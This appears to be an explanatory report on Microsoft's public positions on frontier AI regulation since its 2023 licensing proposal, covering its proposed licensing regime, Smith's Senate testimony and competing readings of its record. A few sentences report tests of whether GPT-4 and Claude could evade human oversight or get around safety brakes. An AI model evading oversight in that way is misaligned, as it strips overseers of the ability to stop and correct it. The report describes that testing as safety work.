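# Microsoft's public positions on frontier AI regulation since its 2023 licensing proposal

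## Background: Microsoft's stake in frontier AI and the rules at issue

Microsoft is an American software and cloud-computing company that develops AI models and is a large shareholder in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft asked governments to license the most capable AI models and the data centres that run them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar request to a US Senate subcommittee earlier that month, but Google had not. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, reported that Google's policy paper of the same week did not ask for a new agency and left the work to existing regulators. Since then, US states have passed frontier AI laws, Congress has considered blocking them, and the European Union has brought its AI Act into force. Microsoft has taken positions on much of this, some in public and some known only from press reports,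 and people disagree about whether it still wants what it asked for in 2023.

### Frontier models and the ways to regulate them

Frontier models are the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software or work as an agent, taking actions on computers with little supervision. Legislators single these models out because a new ability becomes available for all those uses at once, including harmful ones. Pressure to regulate them rose in 2026. *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, attributed the pressure to security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

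A statute needs a fixed threshold for frontier AI, even though the most advanced models keep changing. Legislators have mostly based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk".

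Rules for such models range from voluntary pledges, which are the weakest, to licenses. A company might pledge to test its models for dangerous capabilities. No AI regulator can punish it for falling short, though a consumer-protection agency may treat a broken public promise as deception.

A frontier transparency law makes some of those promises legally binding. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents or face fines, but they do not need permission to release a model.

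Mandatory testing goes further, but how much further depends on who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result. The developer, outside experts or a government institute can run pre-release tests, which check for dangerous capabilities before a model becomes available. If the developer tests its own model and decides for itself whether to release it, the rule is close to a transparency duty. A rule that requires a public body to evaluate and approve the model first amounts to government sign-off, which is much stricter.

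Under liability rules, a developer may release what it likes but must pay for any resulting harm. Where liability belongs on the scale is arguable, because it blocks nothing in advance but the possible damages have no obvious ceiling. A cautious company might prefer a test it can pass before release to the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit.

Under a licensing regime, a developer may not build or release a frontier model until a regulator has granted permission. Government sign-off is narrower, applying to one model at the moment of release. A licence can also cover the model's training and the data centre, set conditions on security or staff, and lapse if the holder breaks them.

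A company at either end of this scale can support preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It can ask Congress to replace fifty sets of state rules with strict federal ones, or to remove the state rules and put nothing in their place. Both requests are called preemption, and the moratorium, a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, raised that ambiguity.

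### Microsoft's three roles

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which contained the licensing proposal, divided the industry into applications, models and infrastructure, and suggested different legal duties for each. Microsoft operates at all three levels, so nearly any rule for frontier AI affects some part of its business.

Microsoft's oldest role in frontier AI is cloud provider. The 2023 paper described a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips, which Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI to develop its GPT models. The cloud business has grown a great deal since. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported annual revenue above $100 billion for the first time from Azure, its cloud service. A licence requirement for data centres would cost a company of that size relatively little and could steer the most sensitive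 work towards operators able to qualify. But cloud operators might have to verify their customers and install a safety brake, Microsoft's term for a built-in means of stopping an AI system. Any rule that delays or cancels training runs also reduces sales of computing time.

Microsoft is also an investor in OpenAI and one of its customers. According to Quartz (2026), it has invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and received a 27% stake when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The two companies loosened their contract in April 2026. Under the terms published by Microsoft (2026), it remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products normally appear first on Azure, but OpenAI may now sell through any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI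 will continue paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap. Heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* gives the rate as 20%.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is looser than it was but still brings in substantial revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found in the quarterly filing that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the company's revenue and more than it earned from Xbox. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gives a higher share, but that figure covers only AI revenue and rests on an analysis of what the filings imply. If a regulator held back an OpenAI model, Microsoft would lose cloud usage and possibly revenue share, and upgrades to its Copilot assistants would be delayed. An accident with an OpenAI model running on Azure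 would also hurt Microsoft, so it has a reason to want these models tested properly. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, another frontier developer, and its July results included a $3.2 billion gain on that investment.

The third role, developer, has changed most since 2023. The licensing paper used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its standard example of an advanced model. By August 2026, Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, was describing a long-term mission of self-sufficiency to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*. In October the company announced MAI-Base-2, a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), of which 80 billion are active at a time. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had used a quarter of the training compute. That account comes from Business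 Insider, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), and the comparison is based on private tests.

The models Microsoft sells under its own name are cheap and perform slightly below the very best. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertised a coding model with 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. Microsoft nonetheless calls its models "frontier models" in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), which announced that American and British government institutes would help to test them.

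The choice of compute threshold could decide whether a frontier law binds Microsoft's own models or mainly those of its partners and competitors. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a token is a fragment of a word). A model with 80 billion active parameters would reach the EU's threshold after about 21 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model today, but would reach California's only after about 200 trillion. California also counts later rounds of training, so the finished model might still cross its threshold.

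### Who speaks for the company

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote the foreword to the 2023 proposal and has made most of the company's prominent statements on AI law since. He is a lawyer by training and has run Microsoft's legal and public-policy work for more than two decades. Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive, ranks above Smith but talks about regulation less often and in more general terms.

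Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024, speaks as the person building the company's models. His warnings concern the technology more than particular bills. Abhijith M B (2026), for example, reported in *Really, really nervous* that Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability in November 2026. Legislators can infer from such a warning that he is worried, but not which law he would support.

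Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, oversees the company's internal rules. Her foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes its work with government testing institutes, so her statements are the best guide to what Microsoft does voluntarily. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher with a long public record on AI safety, became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer in 2020. His remarks carry weight as expert opinion, but he does not set the company's lobbying positions.

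### How to tell what a company wants

Microsoft publishes no single list of the laws it supports and opposes. Its position has to come from pieces of unequal worth.

Testimony and signed papers deserve the most trust, because a named executive takes responsibility for them, anyone can read them, and a witness who knowingly misleads Congress commits a crime. They tend to be general, however. An executive can endorse licensing in principle for years without ever facing a bill that would impose it. Formal comments, the written submissions that agencies invite when they prepare a rule or a plan, are just as public and usually more detailed. A letter on a bill is narrower still, but it is the best evidence of a company's position on that bill, because in it the company asks legislators to pass, amend or reject a particular text. A company can also lose allies by supporting a specific bill, which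 rarely happens when it gives a speech about the need for guardrails.

Lobbying disclosures are reliable but limited. US law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which issues and bills their lobbyists worked on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted, but not which side they took.

Press reports of private lobbying can show which way a company is pushing, and sometimes they are the only source for what it asks for. But they rely on people whom the reader usually cannot identify, and they lose precision as outlets repeat one another. For example, before Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement, Quartz cited Reuters, which cited the Financial Times, for the claim that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud deal. An outsider still cannot tell whether Microsoft planned to sue or was using the threat to bargain.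 Reports from two newsrooms with separate sources would be much stronger evidence.

A letter from a trade association shows what its members could jointly accept. Microsoft belongs to several such associations, including BSA, which represents makers of business software. A member may have argued against a letter and lost, or may be content to let the association ask for something the member would rather not request under its own name. The letter alone does not show whether either happened, so it is weak evidence of Microsoft's position until the company repeats or disowns the view.

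Silence is still weaker evidence of a company's position, and it is easy to read too much into. Microsoft's index of Smith's blog posts lists twelve between September 2025 and July 2026. Their titles concern investments in Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, jobs and skills, data centres, and the spread of AI use. None mentions licensing or frontier models. But Smith was still discussing regulation elsewhere. In an interview published on 9 July 2026, the date of the last post on that list, he criticised the US government for regulating AI without transparent rules (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). Silence becomes more informative when a company has a direct invitation to speak, such as a committee vote on a bill that would bind it, and competitors of the same size take a side.

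### Main events since May 2023

- 25 May 2023: Microsoft publishes *Governing AI* and asks for licences for highly capable models and their data centres.
- 21 July 2023: Microsoft and six other companies make voluntary safety pledges to the White House.
- 12 September 2023: Smith testifies on AI legislation before a Senate judiciary subcommittee.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government.
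- 21 May 2024: Microsoft joins the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, at the Seoul summit.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 8 May 2025: Smith testifies before the Senate Commerce Committee.
- 22 May 2025: The House of Representatives passes a budget bill that contains the moratorium.
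- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.
- August 2025: The European Commission lists Microsoft among the signatories of the EU Code, a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a frontier transparency law.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, and New York enacts its own frontier law, the RAISE Act.
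- 27 April 2026: Microsoft and OpenAI announce their amended agreement.
- 5 May 2026: Microsoft announces testing agreements with the US and UK government institutes.
- 9 July 2026: Smith criticises US policy after what Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, calls abrupt export-control moves on Anthropic and OpenAI.
- September 2026: Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opens a consultation on a code of conduct for the company's own models.
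- 11 October 2026: The BBC releases an interview in which Smith calls for global safety rules and raises government sign-off, as Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reports.
- 13 October 2026: Smith urges governments and industry to create "real and effective safety standards" on the eve of a summit in Dublin.
- 17 November 2026: Microsoft releases seven models of its own.

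## What Microsoft proposed in 2023

Licensing was one of five recommendations in *Governing AI*. The other four were to build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had finished that January; to require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure; to increase transparency and academic access; and to set up joint projects between companies and governments. Some of this needed no new law. For example, Smith suggested that President Biden order federal agencies to buy AI services only from organisations that apply approved frameworks, according to Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (2023). Licensing was a much bigger request because it needed legislation and a new agency.

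### Why only models and data centres needed new law

The paper's three levels match the parts of a product like ChatGPT. The application sends a user's questions to a model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre. Microsoft wanted each company to be responsible for the part it controls.

Microsoft thought existing law was mostly enough for AI applications. The same model can be harmless in a homework tool and harmful in a lending system, but the law already covers lending. A bank may not refuse a mortgage because of the applicant's race, whether or not it uses software to decide. But regulators lacked staff who understood AI, so Microsoft wanted the Food and Drug Administration, for example, to hire people who could judge the use of AI in a clinical trial.

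Models were different because their risks can appear before anyone has chosen a use for them. Microsoft wrote that larger models had shown abilities that smaller ones had not and that no one had predicted. Developers sometimes found a model's limits only after letting some users try it. A banking regulator has no way of catching such risks. Microsoft thought the leading American developers had held themselves to high standards so far, but it did not want to rely on their "good judgment and self-restraint alone", especially since others would be careless or malicious.

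Microsoft included data centres in the proposal as a means of enforcement. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can easily copy them to another country. But training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so a regulator that supervises the data centres can see who is training one.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified beside Smith that September and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argued that most models would fit on a large USB drive and that developers could train them in a data centre anywhere, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). If the United States made it hard to create models, people would create them elsewhere, so he thought it could effectively regulate only their use. Microsoft's answer was for countries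 with similar safety goals to cooperate. Without that cooperation, Dally's objection is serious, because a national licence for data centres doesn't apply abroad.

### The nine elements

The regime Microsoft proposed in 2023 has nine requirements, although the company did not number them. These requirements, referred to here as the 2023 elements, are a fixed baseline for judging the company's later positions.

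1. A new regulator. Microsoft supported a new agency "to bring this licensing regime to life and oversee its implementation". The agency would decide which models need a licence and supervise the companies that hold one. Other agencies would keep their own fields. Smith told the Senate that he did not want to move drug approvals from the Food and Drug Administration to an AI agency.

2. A threshold based first on training compute and later on capabilities. Microsoft called compute a "tractable proxy" for what a model can do, but it expected the proxy to wear out as better algorithms got more from the same number of operations. It wanted governments to start with compute and move "in short order" to a list of abilities that matter for safety and security. A capability test has a weakness of its own: no one can run it on a model that does not exist yet. The regulator would probably still need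 a compute figure to decide who must give notice of a training run.

3. "Advance notification of large training runs." The regulator would learn about a model before the developer had built it, while there was still time to ask questions.

4. Risk assessments "focused on identifying dangerous or breakthrough capabilities". The word "breakthrough" makes this broader than a checklist of known dangers. A developer would also have to look for abilities that no one understood yet.

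5. "Extensive prerelease testing by internal and external experts", with several checkpoints along the way. Microsoft's example of outside testing was the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that had checked whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight. Microsoft did not discuss who would choose the outside experts or pay them.

6. A licence "to develop or deploy a highly capable AI model". Release would depend on the level of risk and on how well users, regulators and others could manage what remained of it. Microsoft was less clear about training. The text mentions a licence to develop a model, but in the accompanying chart the licence for training belongs to the data centre, and the model itself needs one only for deployment.

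7. Licensed data centres with customer checks. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly comply with export controls. Microsoft compared this to the way governments license telecommunications networks. For sensitive uses, the operator would also have to know who was using the model.

8. Monitoring after release and information sharing with the regulator. Microsoft called monitoring "essential" to keeping a released model under human control. Developers would tell the regulator promptly about anything important to safety, and the developer, the data centre operator and the regulator would exchange information about attacks.

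9. Safety brakes for critical infrastructure. The government would define which systems need one, concentrating on those that act with some autonomy on large networks or physical equipment and could do large-scale harm. Developers would build in a way to switch the system off, and operators would test it regularly. These systems could run only in licensed data centres, whose operators would have a second brake in case the first failed.

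The customer checks belong to a wider idea that Microsoft called KY3C. Under "know your customer" rules, banks must verify their clients' identities, assess their risk and monitor their transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft wanted three versions of this duty for AI. A developer would have to know its cloud, which in practice meant using a licensed data centre, either rented or its own. The company dealing directly with a model's users would have to know its customers, at least for sensitive uses. The public should be able to know its content, through labels on AI-generated video or audio. Labelling has little to do with frontier risk, and a government could require it without licensing anyone.

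Microsoft also addressed the objection that an AI system more capable than its operators might learn to get around safety brakes. It replied that the Alignment Research Center's tests had found GPT-4 and Claude unable to do so. Those results applied only to the models of early 2023. Microsoft did not claim that they covered later models, and it cited the need to keep testing as a reason to regulate the most capable ones.

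### One model from training run to release

Suppose a start-up plans a model that needs ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and rents the chips from a cloud company. The training run is above the threshold, so the start-up notifies the regulator before starting. It must use a data centre with a licensed operator. The operator knows who its customer is and can check that the start-up has any licence it needs. Under one option in the May paper, the operator also reports the run to the regulator. A developer who wanted to train in secret would then have to find an operator willing to risk its own licence.

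Suppose a checkpoint test halfway through training shows that a start-up's model is far better at finding software flaws than anyone expected. The start-up would have to inform the regulator, since the result clearly matters for security. It is hard to tell from Microsoft's papers what would happen next, because they call for checkpoints but don't give the regulator an explicit power to stop a training run.

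When training ends, the start-up's staff and the outside experts test the model again. The regulator reviews the results and decides whether the model can be released and for which uses. Microsoft's chart has a licence for "permitted uses", so the regulator could clear the model for office work and reserve its hacking abilities for security firms whose identity the provider has checked. The start-up then offers the model from a licensed data centre and keeps monitoring how it behaves.

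Under Microsoft's 2023 proposal, if a water company wanted to use an already licensed model to control its pumps, the licence would not settle whether that use was safe, because Microsoft wanted operators to test such systems in the setting where they would use them. The company would also need a brake in its own control system, a schedule of tests, and a data centre that could serve as a backup if the brake failed.

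The start-up would have a much harder time if it wanted to publish the weights for anyone to download. People could run the model on unlicensed hardware, without customer checks, and the developer would lose most of its ability to monitor it. Microsoft's condition that powerful models run in licensed data centres comes close to a ban on open release for any model above the threshold, though Microsoft never proposed one. The May chapter on licensing does not mention this consequence, but Smith brought up open source in September.

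### What Microsoft added in July

On 21 July 2023, Microsoft endorsed all the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had drawn up for leading AI companies, in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to have experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to guard against hackers and insiders, to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The promises did not include a licence, and they applied to models more capable than GPT-4 and others already on the market.

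In July, Microsoft (2023) made fourteen commitments, including promises to support a licensing regime, a new regulator and customer checks for AI services. Its language was firmer than in May, when it wrote that it could "envision" requirements such as advance notice and outside testing. In July it wrote that developers above the threshold "should be required" to give notice, assess risks and test before release.

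The same list includes steps Microsoft was ready to take without a law. If it trained a highly capable model itself, it would write a safety plan before training began and have independent outside experts test the model before release. For OpenAI's models, which it sold through its cloud, it promised only to refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI made available. Its promise about its own models required little of Microsoft in 2023, because the frontier models it sold came from OpenAI. That promise covers much more now that the company trains large models of its own.

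### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Licensing gained support in Congress that autumn. On 8 September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for an AI law (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). They led the Senate subcommittee that had heard testimony from Altman in May. The one-page framework, published by Blumenthal's office, began by calling for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

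Much of the senators' proposal resembled Microsoft's plan. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with the oversight body. To keep a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted export controls on advanced models and chips.

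In other areas they went further than Microsoft. They wanted licences for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, whatever the model's general abilities, whereas Microsoft had argued in May that existing law could deal with most applications. They considered giving state attorneys general a share in enforcement, and they wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the industry from capturing its regulator. Developers would have to disclose essential information about their training data.

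The largest addition was liability. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue, and they wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Smith agreed in his written testimony that Congress should replace Section 230 with something better suited to AI, but he did not comment on the right to sue.

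The senators and Microsoft also used the term "safety brakes" differently. The senators listed it under consumer protection and gave two examples: telling people when AI is making a decision about them, and letting them ask for a human review. Microsoft meant a way to shut down an AI system that runs a power grid. Smith still praised the framework for recognising the role of safety brakes, then described his own version.

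### May and September compared

Smith testified on 12 September. His written statement, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), covers nearly the same ground as the May paper, often in the same words, and is usually softer where the two differ.

| Subject | May 2023 paper | September 2023 written testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of frontier models | "we endorse that call" | "appropriate for Congress to consider" |
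| Advance notice of training runs | among the requirements "we envision" | a regime "may require" it |
| Control over deployment | models "will need to be controlled" | controls "may be required" |
| Monitoring after release | "will be essential" | "may also help" |
| Customer checks by cloud operators | operators "should apply" them | "might be appropriate to require" |
| Licences for data centres | "we see a role for licensing" | "see a role for licensing" |
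| Safety brakes | government "should require" them | "Require AI developers to build" them |

Microsoft softened its position on the duties of model developers and on customer checks, but still supported licensed data centres and safety brakes. Smith even added that operators should have to prove they can use the brakes, and he warned against treating the small number of systems involved as an excuse for delay.

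In his testimony, Smith also added a request that Congress consider the effect of licensing on open-source models and the value of an "innovative open source ecosystem". He left out the earlier discussion of compute and capabilities, so the testimony refers to a "discrete class" of frontier models without explaining how a regulator would recognise one.

Near the beginning of the written testimony, Smith describes the senators' proposed licensing regime and independent oversight body and writes that "Microsoft supports this approach". He was commenting on their framework four days after it came out, so he had good reason to write "may" about details they had not settled. The testimony is evidence that Microsoft wanted room to negotiate over what a licence would require, but poor evidence that the company no longer supported licensing.

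In his new material on international rules, Smith also proposed that countries recognise one another's safety evaluations, so that a system judged safe in one could qualify in another. He cited civil aviation as a precedent, since common standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. The idea would suit a company that sells worldwide, but it would also require governments to evaluate AI systems.

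### What Smith said under oath

Smith was firmer in person. He first asked the senators to require licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and to create an independent agency with "real and effective oversight". When Blumenthal asked whether a licensing regime would be enough, Smith said it could not address every issue but was indispensable for the most advanced models and the riskiest applications. For those, he said, "you do need a license from the Government before you go forward". He compared this to needing a driving licence, and said a company could not make its model available until it had been licensed.

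Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, repeatedly asked whether the licence would be for training a model, selling access to it or using it in a product. Smith replied that the answer might vary but that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He added that a developer might have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, much as an aircraft maker keeps its regulator informed while it builds a new plane.

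Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into Office, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith chose the second and compared it to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies that a new Boeing plane is safe before Boeing can sell it to United Airlines. He said a future model, which he called "GPT-12", could likewise need a licence after someone had "in effect, certified" it as safe. He made similar comparisons again in 2026.

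This is effectively government sign-off, and it is clearer than anything in the May paper. But it is narrower on one point, because the May paper described a licence to develop a model as well as to deploy it. Smith's version required approval at release and only disclosure before that, although the data centre would still need its own licence. He went further than the May paper on applications by including the riskiest ones among the things that need a licence, as Blumenthal and Hawley did.

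Smith acknowledged that he had not worked out how to regulate small but dangerous models, a problem he called a conundrum. He asked Ossoff to imagine an academic who builds an open-source model that does only four things well and needs far fewer chips than GPT-4. If one of those things is helping to create a virus that could spread around the world, the model needs controls, but a threshold based on size would miss it. Smith said Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centres so that open-source models could run there safely, but these controls help only if people choose to run the models there.

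Smith also worried about making licences too hard to get. In an interview with GeekWire after the hearing (*Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*), he said a regime open in effect to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards". Critics were already accusing licensing advocates of protecting incumbents, and he did not explain in that remark how he would keep the cost down for smaller developers.

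The third witness, Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, described audits, assessments and certifications as necessary "half measures" that industry tends to turn into box-checking. He wanted Congress to ban some uses of AI outright, including emotion recognition. Smith agreed that half measures were not enough and called for ambition, but he did not address the bans. Hartzog's objection could also apply to a licence based on testing and certification, unless the regulator is willing to refuse licences.

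After the hearing, Smith (2023) answered seven written questions from Hawley about China, user data and Bing Chat's minimum age of 13. In one answer, he disclosed that Chinese law enforcement made 25 legal requests for data in 2021 and 2022 and that Microsoft rejected all of them. The senators did not use the written questions to ask about licences, thresholds or a regulator, so Smith's conversation with Ossoff remained his fullest account from the hearing of how a licence would work.

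Six weeks later, in a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft again backed licensing, calling for "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for frontier models without the qualifications in its September testimony. The paper also described a private forerunner, the joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI had run since 2021. The board reviewed models above certain capability thresholds, including GPT-4, before their first release. This gave Microsoft some experience with pre-release review, though the board was controlled by the two companies with the most to gain from a launch.

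### How Google's position differed

Google and Microsoft agreed on how to regulate AI applications. In the May paper, Microsoft quoted with approval Google's advice that governments should direct existing regulators to update their rules for AI. But the two companies disagreed about whether frontier models needed their own agency.

In June 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that it would rather have a body like NIST advise each industry's regulators than have a "Department of AI". The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* quotes the comment. Search Engine Journal described this as a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central agency offers guidance and the regulators of fields such as banking and medicine apply it. The weakness is that NIST writes standards but cannot enforce them. A general-purpose model might also reach the public before any of those regulators had a reason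 to look at it.

Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), drawing on an interview in another newspaper, reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models. He wanted the government to look at the technology more broadly and thought NIST was well placed to lead. In the summer of 2023, then, Google was willing to accept the licensing that Microsoft was requesting. This makes Microsoft's request more revealing, since a large company could evidently stay on good terms with Washington without asking for licensing.

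### What Microsoft left open

Microsoft gave no figure for the threshold, offering instead to share its technical knowledge with governments and let them set it. It was unclear whether GPT-4 would need a licence. Microsoft used it as an example of a highly capable model, and Blumenthal and Hawley named it as one that should need a licence, but the White House commitments covered only more powerful models. Depending on the threshold, the regime could have covered several models already in use or none.

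Microsoft also did not propose fines or any other penalties, or say what should happen to a model that someone released without permission. A regulator that grants a licence can presumably take it away, which would be a severe punishment for a cloud company but would mean little to a developer who never applied.

The licensing chapter also did not say who pays when a licensed model causes harm. Certification does not normally protect an aircraft maker from lawsuits after a crash, but an AI developer could argue that it had met every safety condition the government set. The value of a licence depends heavily on whether a court should accept that defence. Microsoft said that people who design and operate AI must answer to the law, but that statement is compatible with almost any liability rule.

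The proposal also left some practical details open. Microsoft acknowledged that it had not settled who should collect and keep customer data when a developer, a cloud operator and an application company all serve the same user. It also set no deadline for the regulator to decide on a licence, so a developer with a finished model could not tell how long it would have to wait. Smith himself raised the danger of government slowing "everything down" in his exchange with Ossoff, and answered it with industry standards, national regulation and international coordination.

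There was no timetable for the law itself either. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. Smith was more cautious, guessing in his GeekWire interview that the White House would act first and that some legislation might start to move in 2024. The two senators did not introduce a bill for federal evaluation of advanced AI until September 2025, and it would have the Energy Department design a permanent system, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported.

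## Three readings of Microsoft's record

Congress did not enact the licensing regime that Microsoft asked for in 2023. The company's statements and actions since then can be read in three ways. On the retreat reading, Microsoft asked for strict rules when they were unlikely to pass and dropped them once legislators wrote real bills and an administration hostile to regulation took office. On the consistency reading, it has always wanted one national regime for a few very capable models, so its caution about state laws fits the 2023 paper. On the self-interest reading, it supports rules that help its business and backed licensing in 2023 for that reason.

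The retreat and constancy readings conflict because they give different accounts of what Microsoft did. The self-interest reading is about Microsoft's motive and is compatible with either account. A company can hold a position for years because it benefits from it, or abandon the position because it no longer does.

### Retreat

The argument that Microsoft has retreated starts with how little it risked in 2023. Blumenthal opened the September hearing by promising that there would be regulation. But John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, thought his colleagues were far from ready to write a good bill and predicted "baby steps", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. If Microsoft agreed with Kennedy, it could endorse licensing without expecting to have to apply for a licence.

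An exchange between Smith and Hawley at the same hearing supports this reading. Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, to 18, and Smith would not commit to it. He said he was not asking for trust, and "that's why you have a licensing obligation". Hawley replied that there was no such obligation yet. The age limit had little to do with frontier models, and Smith gave as his reason for refusing that he wanted eighth-graders to be able to get help with algebra. Still, Microsoft could have raised the age limit itself, and Smith responded to the request by citing a law that did not exist.

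Hartzog (2023) offers a reason to expect such support to fade. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, he wrote that companies find it easy to renounce practices outside their business model but go quiet about the dubious tools that make them money. He was writing about the industry's ethical principles and did not accuse Microsoft of insincerity about licensing, but the same logic applies to a company that endorses a law before anyone has drafted it.

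Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) come closer to supporting the charge that Microsoft retreated in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and collected press reports and other public material. They concluded that many companies that support regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private". This claim, for which they cite two press articles, is about the industry as a whole, so it makes a retreat by Microsoft plausible but doesn't show that one happened.

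A company can also drop a proposal because critics have persuaded it to. In November 2023, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned that an AI "super-regulator" could end up with redundant or conflicting jurisdiction. It favoured incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without a drastic increase in their capacity. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, added practical objections. A crash test works because it imitates real crashes, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new licence. These arguments may have convinced Microsoft, but one would then expect it to say so, since it would have no reason to be embarrassed about taking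 good advice.

If the retreat reading is right, Microsoft's requests should have become weaker as binding laws became more likely. It should have kept praising guardrails in speeches while asking for less in its comments on bills. It should have dropped the most demanding elements of its 2023 proposal, the new regulator and the licence itself, first. It might have returned to strict language later, but mostly in places where no vote was imminent.

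### Constancy

The best evidence that Microsoft's position has stayed the same is what Smith told senators in 2023. He said it would be a mistake to expect "one single agency or one single licensing regime" to deal with everything, and he warned against demanding licences from people who "don't need a license for what they're doing". Someone who said that could oppose a broad AI bill in 2025 without changing his mind. The May paper had already left most applications to existing law.

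His preference for national rules is nearly as old. The national regulation he described to Ossoff did not include a separate role for the states. His comparison with aviation also suggests a single national system, because Boeing needs a federal certificate for an aircraft but doesn't need another from Texas. A company that wanted AI regulation to work this way would oppose fifty state regimes.

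Reading Microsoft's position as constant requires some inference, however, because preemption was not among the elements of its 2023 proposal. When Smith brought up state governments at the hearing, he praised the governors of California, North Dakota and Virginia for working out how to use AI in health care, schools and public services. He also welcomed a framework whose two sponsors, both former state attorneys general, wanted state attorneys general to help enforce the law. States can enforce a federal law without writing their own, so his support for the framework was compatible with preemption. But preempting state law does not seem to have been a priority for him in 2023.

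The reading also depends on Microsoft wanting a national regime. That would explain why the company might oppose a state law when Congress had a replacement, but it would not adequately explain support for removing state laws with no federal rules to follow.

If the constancy reading is right, Microsoft should have kept asking Congress for binding duties on frontier developers, even when the White House did not want any. It should have objected to state bills only for conflicting rules or excessive breadth, and been willing to accept similar federal duties. It should also have been friendlier to a narrow bill on frontier models than to a broad one covering everyday uses of AI.

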